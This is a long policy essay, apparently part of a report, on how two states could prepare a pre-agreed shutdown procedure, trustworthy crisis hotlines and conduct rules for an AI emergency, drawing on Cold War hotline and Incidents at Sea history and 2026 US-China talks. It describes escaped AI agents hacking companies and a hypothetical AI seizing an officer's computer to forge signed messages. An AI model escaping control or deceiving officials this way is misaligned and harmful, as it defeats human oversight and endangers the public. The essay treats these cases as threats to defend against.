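Trade agreements pose a similar problem, because consumers and exporters gain while particular industries lose. In the 1960s American negotiators made concessions that Congress then refused to enact, so foreign governments had little reason to make their best offers. The Trade Act of 1974 introduced "fast track", under which Congress set goals for the negotiators and the president consulted Congress during the talks. Both chambers then had to vote within a fixed time, without amendments, on the bill to carry out the agreement.

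Congress approved a world trade agreement this way in 1979 and the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. Bargaining still took place, but it moved to the period before the president submitted the bill, when committees could still ask for changes.

Under fast track, an agreement did not take effect unless Congress approved it, and the procedure itself lapsed unless Congress renewed it. It lapsed in 1994, returned in 2002 after the House approved it by 215 to 212, lapsed in 2007, returned in 2015 and lapsed again in July 2021. A majority of the House could also switch off the deadline for voting on an agreement, because the deadline was part of the House's own rules. The House did this by 224 to 195 in April 2008, after President Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia. Congress did not approve that agreement until 2011.

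The Independent Payment Advisory Board had a much stronger default but never acted. Congress created it in 2010 to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. If forecasts showed spending per person growing faster than a target, the board's 15 members had to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much. If the board proposed nothing, the health secretary had to propose the savings instead.

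No president ever nominated a member. Spending grew slowly enough that the forecasts never required a proposal, so nobody had to deal with the vacancies. Critics said the board would ration care, although the law forbade that, and members of Congress from both parties disliked giving up control over payments. To protect the board, the law allowed Congress to abolish it by special resolution only in 2017, and only with a three-fifths vote in each chamber. Congress did not pass the resolution that year, but it repealed the board in an ordinary budget law in February 2018, much as it had rewritten its own automatic spending cuts.

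### What separates the successes from the failures

Robyn, who oversaw military bases in the Obama administration, says base closure works only if everyone agrees that the action is good for the many although it hurts a few, and if the individual decisions don't involve any wider political division. She argues that the federal budget meets neither condition, so Congress would be very unlikely to authorise such a procedure for it. The cases also differ in whether members knew who would lose and what happened if Congress did nothing.

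| Procedure | Agreement on the goal | Did members know who would lose? | Deadline | If Congress did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base closures, 1988 to 1995 | Broad | Not when they authorised the round | 45 days | The bases closed |
| Requests for a new round, 2012 to 2017 | Weaker | No, but many feared for their own base | None | No round |
| Fast track | Broad in 1974, narrow by 2002 | Partly | Fixed, but either chamber could change it | The agreement failed |
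| Medicare board | Weak | Largely, because the law shielded hospitals from cuts until 2020 | Yearly | The savings would have taken effect |

The Medicare board failed despite having a deadline and a favourable default, while fast track produced trade agreements for decades without one. Agreement on the goal therefore looks like the most important condition. But these are only a few cases from one country, and the early base closures were helped by the shrinking of the military at the end of the Cold War. Congress also did not authorise a new round of closures after 2005, even though it was uncertain who would lose.

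### A standing panel for States A and B

The two states could use this procedure to prepare their emergency response before a crisis. A standing panel in each country would publish criteria, such as how many AI chips a site has and whether a hospital depends on it. It would then use these to match each site to a response, such as cutting its outside links or cutting its power for a day. The government could return the package once but not edit it.

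Each legislature would receive both countries' lists as a single package, so a member who wanted to free a data centre at home would have to vote to free B's as well. The first package would need approval along with the treaty. Later packages would take effect unless either legislature rejected them within 45 days, in which case the previous year's package would stay in force. Any exemption for a listed site would have to go back through the panel, so that a government could not repeat what Clinton did in 1995. To avoid a repeat of 2005, the treaty should limit the package to emergency measures and require an outside estimate of their cost.

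The procedure is far too slow to use during an emergency. The 2005 round took about ten years from authorisation to the end of the closures, and the commission's part alone took months. Even a yearly package will miss data centres that open between revisions, so the law should let the panel add a site provisionally as soon as it meets the published criteria. If an escaped system requires a response that nobody listed, ministers will have to decide without the panel.

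A faction could interfere with appointments to the panel more easily than with the vote. A president who disliked the panel could leave it empty, and an adversary who could not win over a majority of the legislature might need to win over only five of the panel's nine members. To prevent an empty panel, the law could apply the same rules that keep the three engineers in post. Published criteria and open hearings would also make a corrupt change to the list easier to notice.

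The losers would be easier to predict than they were for military bases, because a few companies own most of the large data centres. These companies would probably fight the creation of the panel, as members of Congress have fought new base closures. Compensation for false alarms would reduce their losses, but it would not help a company that expected a real emergency to halt its most profitable work.

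It is also doubtful that the parties share a goal. Some politicians think an uncontrolled AI is the main danger, while others are more afraid of a government that can switch off an industry. B may also suspect that A's panel has chosen criteria that hit B's newest data centres hardest. These divisions would make it hard to agree on a package that set the general pace of AI development. The states are more likely to agree on the narrower aim of ensuring that somebody can stop a model running at ten sites when nobody will take responsibility for it. The panel's authority should be limited to that aim.

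## Building a crisis hotline that works and can be trusted

If an AI system escapes and the response needed is one that no panel has listed, the governments of A and B will have to work it out together. Their draft clause requires each to meet within an hour if the other asks. They therefore need a hotline, a direct link that both keep ready for emergencies.

A hotline can fail in four ways: the connection is down, someone forges or alters a message, nobody with authority answers, or the right person answers truthfully but the other side doesn't believe them. Good equipment can largely prevent broken connections and forgeries, but whether someone with authority answers and is believed depends on the two governments.

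### How the Washington-Moscow line worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. A harsher message arrived before they had answered. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) calls this their first bilateral arms control agreement and dates the line's opening to 30 August. Crypto Museum gives 13 July, but it also reproduces a press photograph of a Soviet teleprinter that reached the Pentagon on 26 August, so 30 August is more likely.

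The Washington–Moscow hotline used teleprinters and never had a red telephone. Each side typed messages in its own language, and translators worked at the receiving end. Writing gave everyone time to think and reduced the risk of misunderstanding. In the 1960s it was also very hard to encrypt speech reliably without revealing secret technology to the other side.

The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio link through Tangier was the backup. People accidentally cut the cable several times, and one of them was a Finnish farmer with a bulldozer. Most accounts describe hourly tests, with Washington sending on even hours and Moscow on odd ones, though the museum mentions only daily tests.

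A Norwegian company, STK, built the cipher machines. Both sides accepted it as neutral, although Norway belonged to NATO and STK was a subsidiary of the American company ITT. The machines combined each message with a punched tape of random characters that the operators used only once. Each government made its own tapes and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, and the embassy delivered them to the terminal there. The Soviet Union therefore didn't have to rely on American keys or reveal how its own cipher machines worked.

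In 1971 the two governments agreed to replace the radio link with two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, which began operating in 1978. Fax machines, added in the mid-1980s, could send maps and photographs. Since 2008 the line has used email over a dedicated computer network, with a chat function for the operators. A fibre-optic cable carries the traffic, and the satellites are now the backup.

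Separate routes, like separate detectors, help most if they fail for different reasons. A route that is down 2 percent of the time is unavailable for about 175 hours a year. Two such routes, failing independently, would both be down for about three and a half hours a year. But a large enough disaster could destroy both at once. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the line could not survive a nuclear exchange.

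Because the danger A and B face is an AI system that attacks computers, they should keep at least one hotline route that shares no software with the others, even if it is as slow as a radio teleprinter.

### The wars of 1967 and 1973

The Soviet Union first used the line in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had to order a temporary connection to the White House. The two governments exchanged 20 messages during the war, including three about the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think they were attacking Egypt.

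Two days later, Premier Alexei Kosygin used the line to threaten that, unless the fighting stopped within hours, Soviet action might lead to a clash and a "grave catastrophe". He had already complained that Johnson's assurances about Israel did not match what Israel was doing in Syria. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day, at least partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights. The connection had worked, the messages were genuine and both leaders had answered, but Kosygin did not believe what Johnson told him about Israel.

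In the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the line to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. He sent his most alarming message through the Soviet ambassador, who telephoned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the evening of 24 October and read him a letter in which Brezhnev said he might have to consider acting alone. American officials put their forces on a higher nuclear alert that night. Leaders who have a hotline can still send threats through other channels, so A and B should agree which channel counts if two messages conflict.

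Historians disagree about whether faster communication always made these crises safer. Miller writes that the hotline can calm or inflame a crisis, depending on what people send through it. Kissinger wrote that he used it in the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, in a study of the 1967 crisis that Miller cites, found that the leaders exchanged messages so quickly that they overlooked an important meeting between diplomats. But Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary in 1983, called the line "invaluable in major crises". Nobody can know how the same crises would have gone without it. The Liberty messages are the best evidence in its favour, because they explained a specific military movement before anyone had misread it.

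### Why a secret message can still be altered

Messages encrypted with one-time tape are perfectly secret if the tape's characters are random and nobody else has a copy. But an attacker who controls the cable may be able to change a message without having the tape.

Suppose State A reports 3 affected sites and the next digit on the tape is 8. A's machine adds them, drops the tens and sends 1. An attacker who guesses that the true digit is 3, and wants State B to read 9, adds the difference, 6, to the transmitted digit and sends 7. B's machine subtracts 8 from 7 and wraps the result, −1, around to 9, so B receives a readable report of 9 sites. The teleprinters combined electrical pulses rather than decimal digits, but they had the same weakness. Standard message formats make such guesses easier.

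To prevent this, A and B need message authentication, a way to check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. They could share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, for each message. If the message is a number *m* and *p* is a large prime number, the sender attaches the tag

t = (a × m + b) mod p

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. With p = 101, a = 17 and b = 40, the message 3 gets the tag 91. The message 9 would need the tag 92. An attacker who has seen only the message 3 and its tag cannot work that out, because 101 pairs of *a* and *b* would produce what he has seen, and each pair gives a different tag for 9. His chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101. If *p* has 39 digits, the chance is negligible.

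This protection doesn't depend on how much computing power the attacker has, which is useful if the attacker may be an AI system. But it requires new secret numbers for every message, and the embassies could deliver them as they once delivered tapes.

The tag should also cover the date and a serial number, so that the receiver can detect a resent old warning or a missing message. Both sides know *a* and *b*, so either could have produced the tag, and it can't prove to a third country which side wrote the message. To prove that, the sender needs a digital signature like those on the monitoring body's reports.

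Even a valid signature proves only that someone had the signing key. An AI system that has taken over an officer's computer may get the officer to sign a false message. A and B could keep the keys on offline devices that display the whole message, and require two officers to approve each message.

### Faked leaders' voices and video

People have impersonated officials without AI. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. Its information minister later insisted that the call had come from a verified number at the Indian ministry, though a displayed number is easy to fake. India said its minister had made no such call.

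AI has since made voices and faces easy to fake too. In September 2024, US Senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. He hung up after the caller pressed him with oddly political questions. In 2025, the State Department warned that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

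The simplest defence is for an officer who receives a surprising call to hang up and call back on a number that the two governments exchanged in person, never one the caller supplies. This fails if the attacker controls the telephone network, so the officer should also ask for confirmation over the text line.

Codes help when there is no time to call back. Each side could keep a sealed card of numbered questions and random answers, and cross out each pair after using it. One answer could be a duress code, showing that someone is forcing the speaker to talk.

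Staff who know each other can notice a request that is out of character, as Cardin did. But they should not trust a familiar voice, because an impostor can copy it. A and B could agree that no voice or video call authorises anything until a signed text confirms it. Leaders in a hurry will find this rule irritating, so it has to apply to presidents as well as duty officers.

### Washington's unanswered calls to Beijing

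The United States and China have had a secure presidential telephone line since 1998, a defence line since 2008 and a hotline on cybercrime since 2016. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, found that Beijing rarely uses these links when a crisis breaks out. Some of the contacts below went through ordinary diplomatic or radio channels.

| Year | What happened | What became of the American attempt to talk |
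|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them |
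| 2020 | Chinese officials feared that President Trump would provoke a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart on the defence line and reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | American forces shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call on the defence line |

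Washington complains that Beijing stops answering in the situations the hotlines are for. After the balloon incident, American officials said they had understood the defence line to be for such cases. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

Beijing has several reasons to be wary of crisis hotlines. Chinese officials compare them to seatbelts for speeding drivers, arguing that the United States has less reason to keep its ships and aircraft away from China if it can always explain itself afterwards. They also think that agreed rules would legitimise US operations near China, and that stability depends on Washington respecting China's political system and core interests. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassurance would waste. Hu Bo of Peking University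 adds that the weaker military power cannot safely be as open as the stronger one.

Another, more practical reason is that Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak to a foreign government, and doing so might expose them to charges of foreign influence. So they wait until the leaders have settled on a position, which can take days.

The argument about seatbelts is weaker in an AI emergency, because an escaped system also threatens the side that stays silent. In 2020, when China feared an American attack, it took the call. But B might not yet know that it is in danger, and its leaders might suspect that A is calling to gather information or shift the blame. Even if B's leaders wanted to help, the problem of authority would remain.

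Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal from Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text line that lets staff acknowledge a message without replying to it. A and B could go further by authorising duty officers in advance to send a few standard replies, such as "we have received this", "we see affected sites too" and "we are cutting the power under the agreement". Their leaders would still write anything more political.

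A and B should use the hotline to coordinate a shutdown rather than to authorise it, so that neither can block it by staying silent.

Unofficial contacts can help when official ones stop. Such contacts had passed on China's worries before Milley's call. Freeman and McFarland therefore recommend protecting meetings between retired officers and appointing a non-political American coordinator who would stay on when the presidency changes hands.

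### A line with many parties

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their organisation, the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, also promotes CATALINK, a proposed crisis communication system for many governments. If one government refuses to talk to another, it may still talk to a third. CATALINK's designers want simple equipment, with published designs that rivals can inspect, and a network that keeps working when the internet fails.

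A shared hotline would avoid the need for a separate line between every pair of states. Nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 such lines (9 × 8 / 2), and many of those pairs have none. Third parties can also help in a crisis. Miller describes how American diplomats helped India and Pakistan step back from war in 2002, and suggests that direct lines to both countries would make such mediation easier.

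A shared system would also let A send one signed warning to every member at once, so B could not later deny that A had given it.

But a flaw in the shared equipment would affect every member, while 36 different lines would be unlikely to fail together. Leaders may also speak less frankly to a group, and an unfriendly member could flood the system with false warnings. CATALINK is still a proposal, so there is no record of how governments behave when using it. A and B could use a shared system for formal notices and keep a private line for everything else.

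### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China has consistently wanted to reopen that issue.

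Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, describes an incident, reported by CNN, that supports the case for such a channel. In the spring, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. The Americans could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but would have had little reason to believe the answer unless China also offered something they could check, such as an inspection in port.

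Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says "AI incidents". Both versions also announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

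The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but China's list does not use it. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that a faulty chatbot is not "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident or includes Bessent's national security test.

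The November talks added a principle but no details about the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work.

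The two militaries are working on a separate arrangement. The September list included a plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels. The American summary does not report a signed memorandum.

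By early December neither government had said publicly which incidents should be reported, which office would answer, or how soon it must reply. Nor had either described the equipment or how staff would authenticate messages. They may have settled some of this privately, and there are good reasons to keep codes and cable routes secret. There is less reason to hide what counts as an incident or how soon the other side must respond, since companies and agencies need to know when to report one.

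Authority looks like the hardest part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical ability to test models, authority over national security and access to the top leaders. An engineer who answered the hotline might understand the incident but be unable to order a response, while a general might be able to order one without understanding the incident. Each government could put both in the same room, with a diplomat who can reach its leader at any hour.

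It will take longer for each side to believe what the other reports. In the interview where he praised the agreement, Bessent also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that each side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests shared terms and joint or parallel scenario exercises. The governments could start with those, because an exercise costs little and lets each side check the other's reports against facts both already know.

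The American-Russian cyber link of 2013 is a partial model for A and B. It uses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange routine military notices, to send technical warnings about malware that one side might mistake for an attack. A and B could likewise attach signed power readings and samples of the suspect software to every warning, and state what they do not yet know.

### A drill schedule and the signs of a line on paper

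Regular use keeps a line working. Miller cites reports that American and Russian officers used their line over Syria as often as ten or twelve times a day. A and B will have few real incidents to report, so they need drills. The drill messages should look nothing like real warnings, as NORAD's experience in 1980 suggests.

| How often | What A and B do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Take turns to send a numbered text, rotating among the routes | The other side acknowledges it within five minutes |
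| Weekly | Insert an altered message, an old one and one with a false signature | The equipment rejects all three and the staff report them |
| Monthly, at an unannounced time | Ask for an official who can order a shutdown | The official joins within an hour, including at night and on holidays |
| Every three months | Cut the main cable and stage a video call from a fake leader | Staff switch routes, call back and refuse the fake order |
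| Yearly | Run a full exercise with ministers, translators and the three engineers | Both governments decide before the shutdown deadline, and publish their response times |

A clean drill record is only limited evidence that officials will answer in a crisis. Officials who miss one call in ten would still have a 28 percent chance of passing all 12 monthly drills in a year. They may also be more willing to answer during a calm month than during a quarrel. A and B should therefore agree to continue the drills even if they suspend all other military and diplomatic contact.

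Some signs suggest that a line exists only on paper:

- the governments have announced it but have not told each other which office will answer
- they are still arguing about rank or equipment years later, as India and China were in 2018 over a hotline they had agreed on in 2010
- duty officers need permission from above even to acknowledge a message
- test calls go unanswered, as South Korea's did after North Korea stopped picking up in April 2023
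- one side cancels drills whenever relations get worse
- leaders use their private telephones for anything important
- after each failure the governments negotiate a new channel, without finding out why nobody answered the old one

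## Agreeing on rules of conduct and routine notification

Rules of conduct can make incidents rarer, while a hotline lets a government explain them afterwards. The rules also help each side tell an accident from an attack, because both know what ordinary behaviour looks like. Rivals can agree on such rules without giving up any weapons, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972. Their agreement was still in force fifty years later.

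### The Incidents at Sea agreement

As the Soviet navy spread across the oceans in the 1960s, Soviet and American ships followed each other closely, and some captains and pilots risked collisions to make the other side give way. On two successive days in May 1967, Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan. Late that year, an American tug and a Soviet spy trawler collided off Vietnam (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making low passes over the carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The historian David Winkler has listed some 250 hostile encounters from the Cold War, according to a review of his book (Naval Historical Foundation, 2018). Both governments came to fear that such an encounter could start a war.

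Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. According to Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a Soviet interpreter later told the Americans privately that Soviet naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity and skill to handle ships so close to a rival. The naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to their practical approach and the lack of publicity.

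The agreement lets each navy keep spying on the other. A ship that follows another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not endanger it. Ships must stay out of the other side's formations and keep clear of a carrier that is launching aircraft. Neither ships nor aircraft may stage mock attacks. Ships may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them. Each side announces dangerous activities at sea, usually three to five days ahead, according to a summary by the research group FAS.

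The crews shared no language, so the navies worked out a set of coded signals. One meant that the sending ship was towing survey equipment a given number of metres behind it.

The Soviet negotiators also wanted a minimum distance between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused and insisted on general rules of good seamanship, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the subject. Richard Moss of the Naval War College writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Russian officials were still raising it in 2016 and 2017. A fixed distance is easier to check, but with one a captain also knows exactly how close he may come. Without one, the two sides can disagree about the same event. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the American destroyer Porter at a height of 300 feet. Moss thinks the case for fixed distances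 has grown stronger, because radar and satellite positioning now make them easy to measure and planes no longer need to come close to see a ship.

Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and the two navies meet every year to review them. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, his American counterpart, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, falsely told him that the Americans were still searching it. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The two delegations then agreed to ban mock attacks on merchant ships as well.

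The reviews were also confidential. Winkler writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that American staff stamped the papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and that at one meeting a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The admiral could hardly have said this in front of journalists.

### Whether the agreement or the thaw reduced incidents

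Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

However, relations were also improving in other ways. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, then rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with over 200 vessels. A fall over two years could therefore have been another temporary drop. They list three reasons why both sides wanted restraint by 1972: they feared escalation, relations were thawing, and each now had spy ships the other could harass. Any of these might have reduced incidents without a written agreement. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation.

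The early 1980s are a better test, because the thaw had ended. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the USS Harlan County to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea and counted eight incidents involving Soviet forces in just over two weeks. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow might call a postponement a breach, and that the review existed to handle complaints about such incidents. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the US delegation went to Moscow but turned down the lavish outings, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

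In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The United States protested through the agreement, and the harassment stopped. The American side made concessions too: John Lehman, the navy secretary, said that year that his pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint.

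Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The thaw had ended by then, so if it alone had caused the fall, incidents should have returned to their old level. The size of the agreement's effect is still uncertain, because Lehman was judging his own service's work and Soviet captains had gained more than ten years of experience. The cases in which one navy complained and the other changed a specific practice are stronger evidence than the totals.

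The agreement did not help when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had a right to be where it was. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones that had entered waters off Crimea claimed by the Soviet Union. The agreement covered only the high seas, and the governments had to settle the legal question separately.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centres began work the following year, and their first task was to pass on notices of missile launches, including those that the 1972 agreement required. Under a 1988 agreement, each side announces every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead and gives the planned date, launch area and impact area.

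Later treaties added many other kinds of notice. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the centres reported when a new missile left its factory, when a weapon moved between bases and when inspectors were coming. Staff are on duty at all hours, and the messages follow fixed formats, so an officer can read them without waiting for a diplomat to interpret them. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone, or nearly six a day.

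This traffic gives each side a record it can check. Suppose that one in a hundred of A's notices were false and that B could test each one against its own satellites. The chance that B would find no false notice in 300 checks is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

A clean record of that length therefore makes it unlikely that A lies even that often. Leaders who use a hotline once in ten years cannot build such a record. A clean record doesn't prove that A would tell the truth in an emergency, when it would have the most to gain from lying. But B would receive the emergency message from staff it knows, in a form it recognises, and could compare the message with thousands of ordinary ones.

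A notice is useless if it never reaches the people watching the screens, as seems to have happened with Norway's research rocket in 1995.

Most of these exchanges have now ended. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the treaty's data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the limits on weapons as long as the United States did, but that promise does not restore the notifications (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

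A separate 1988 agreement covers launch notices, and it did not expire with New START. Both governments said in 2023 that they would continue the notices. In November 2024 Russia used the centres to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, although the 1988 agreement did not cover that type. On the day New START expired, a Russian military analyst urged both countries to keep exchanging launch notices, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*.

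In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, stating the class of missile, the time, the area and the direction (Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026)). Russia's foreign ministry rejected the call ten days later, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Rejecting a general appeal does not end Russia's agreement with Washington, but it is not publicly clear how fully the two sides still follow it.

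### Weaker rules between the United States and China

In January 1998 the defence ministries of the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including theirs, endorsed a voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which contains signals and safety measures. That November the two ministries signed memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on behaviour when ships meet, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015. Parts of the rules on encounters, including the ban on mock attacks, come from the 1972 agreement.

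On paper this covers most of what the Soviet agreement did, yet dangerous encounters have continued, mainly because of a legal dispute. China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while the United States regards those waters as open to all navies. Safety rules can do little about risks that one side creates on purpose, and Redden and Saunders conclude that China sometimes does this to make the surveillance too dangerous to continue. They quote a Chinese officer who told Americans that his side valued its people's safety but put national security first.

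The rules also did not cover many of the vessels involved. In March 2009 three Chinese government ships and two cargo ships harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable and tried to snag the cable it was towing. Only one of the five belonged to the navy. Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 talks, argues that an agreement between navies would not have applied to the other four. He also opposes a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement for other reasons, including the prestige it would give China's navy. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) also notes that past talks on naval risk left out coastguards, and that cyberattacks on ships did not exist when the 1972 agreement was negotiated.

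Winkler gives two more explanations in his Naval Institute article. First, each side now tends to learn about alleged violations from social media, which makes it harder for an admiral to admit a mistake. Second, the 1972 signatories acted for their heads of government, whereas defence ministries signed the Chinese texts, which seem to carry less weight in Beijing. He recommends making the safety rules an agreement between the two governments.

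### Conduct rules for AI systems

An autonomous ship that swerves towards a rival's destroyer may be following an order, misreading its sensors or malfunctioning, and it has no captain to explain which. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" for such cases, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Lauren Kahn made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023.

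Both proposals concern military machines, but software agents raise the same difficulty. If one of the companies that OpenAI's escaped agents hacked in July 2026 had run a rival country's power stations, that country's government might have mistaken the hack for an American attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for extending such rules to networks in June 1989, when they signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*. It covers harmful interference with the other side's command networks, as well as accidental border crossings and dangerous use of lasers. States A and B could adapt the rules as follows.

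| Between navies | Between A's and B's AI systems |
|---|---|
| Keep well clear of the other side's ships | Keep agents away from the other country's hospitals, power grid and military command networks |
| Signal what the ship is doing | Give each agent a signed label that names its operator and a contact |
| Stage no mock attacks | Never rehearse a cyberattack on the other side's live systems |
| Announce dangerous exercises days ahead | Announce large tests, and planned shutdowns of listed data centres |
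| Complain through attachés and meet every year | Complain through named engineers and meet every three months |

The rules would not forbid espionage, because neither government would sign them if they did. They would have to cover private companies and contractors, since an agreement that bound only the two armies would leave the same gap that the Impeccable incident exposed. Each state would be responsible for the companies on its territory.

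An escaped AI system would ignore the rules and might steal a label. The rules would still make such a system easier to notice, because an unlabelled agent would stand out if ordinary agents carried labels. A label is weaker evidence than a naval signal, though, because the other side can also see the ship sending the signal.

### Advance notice and a five-line form

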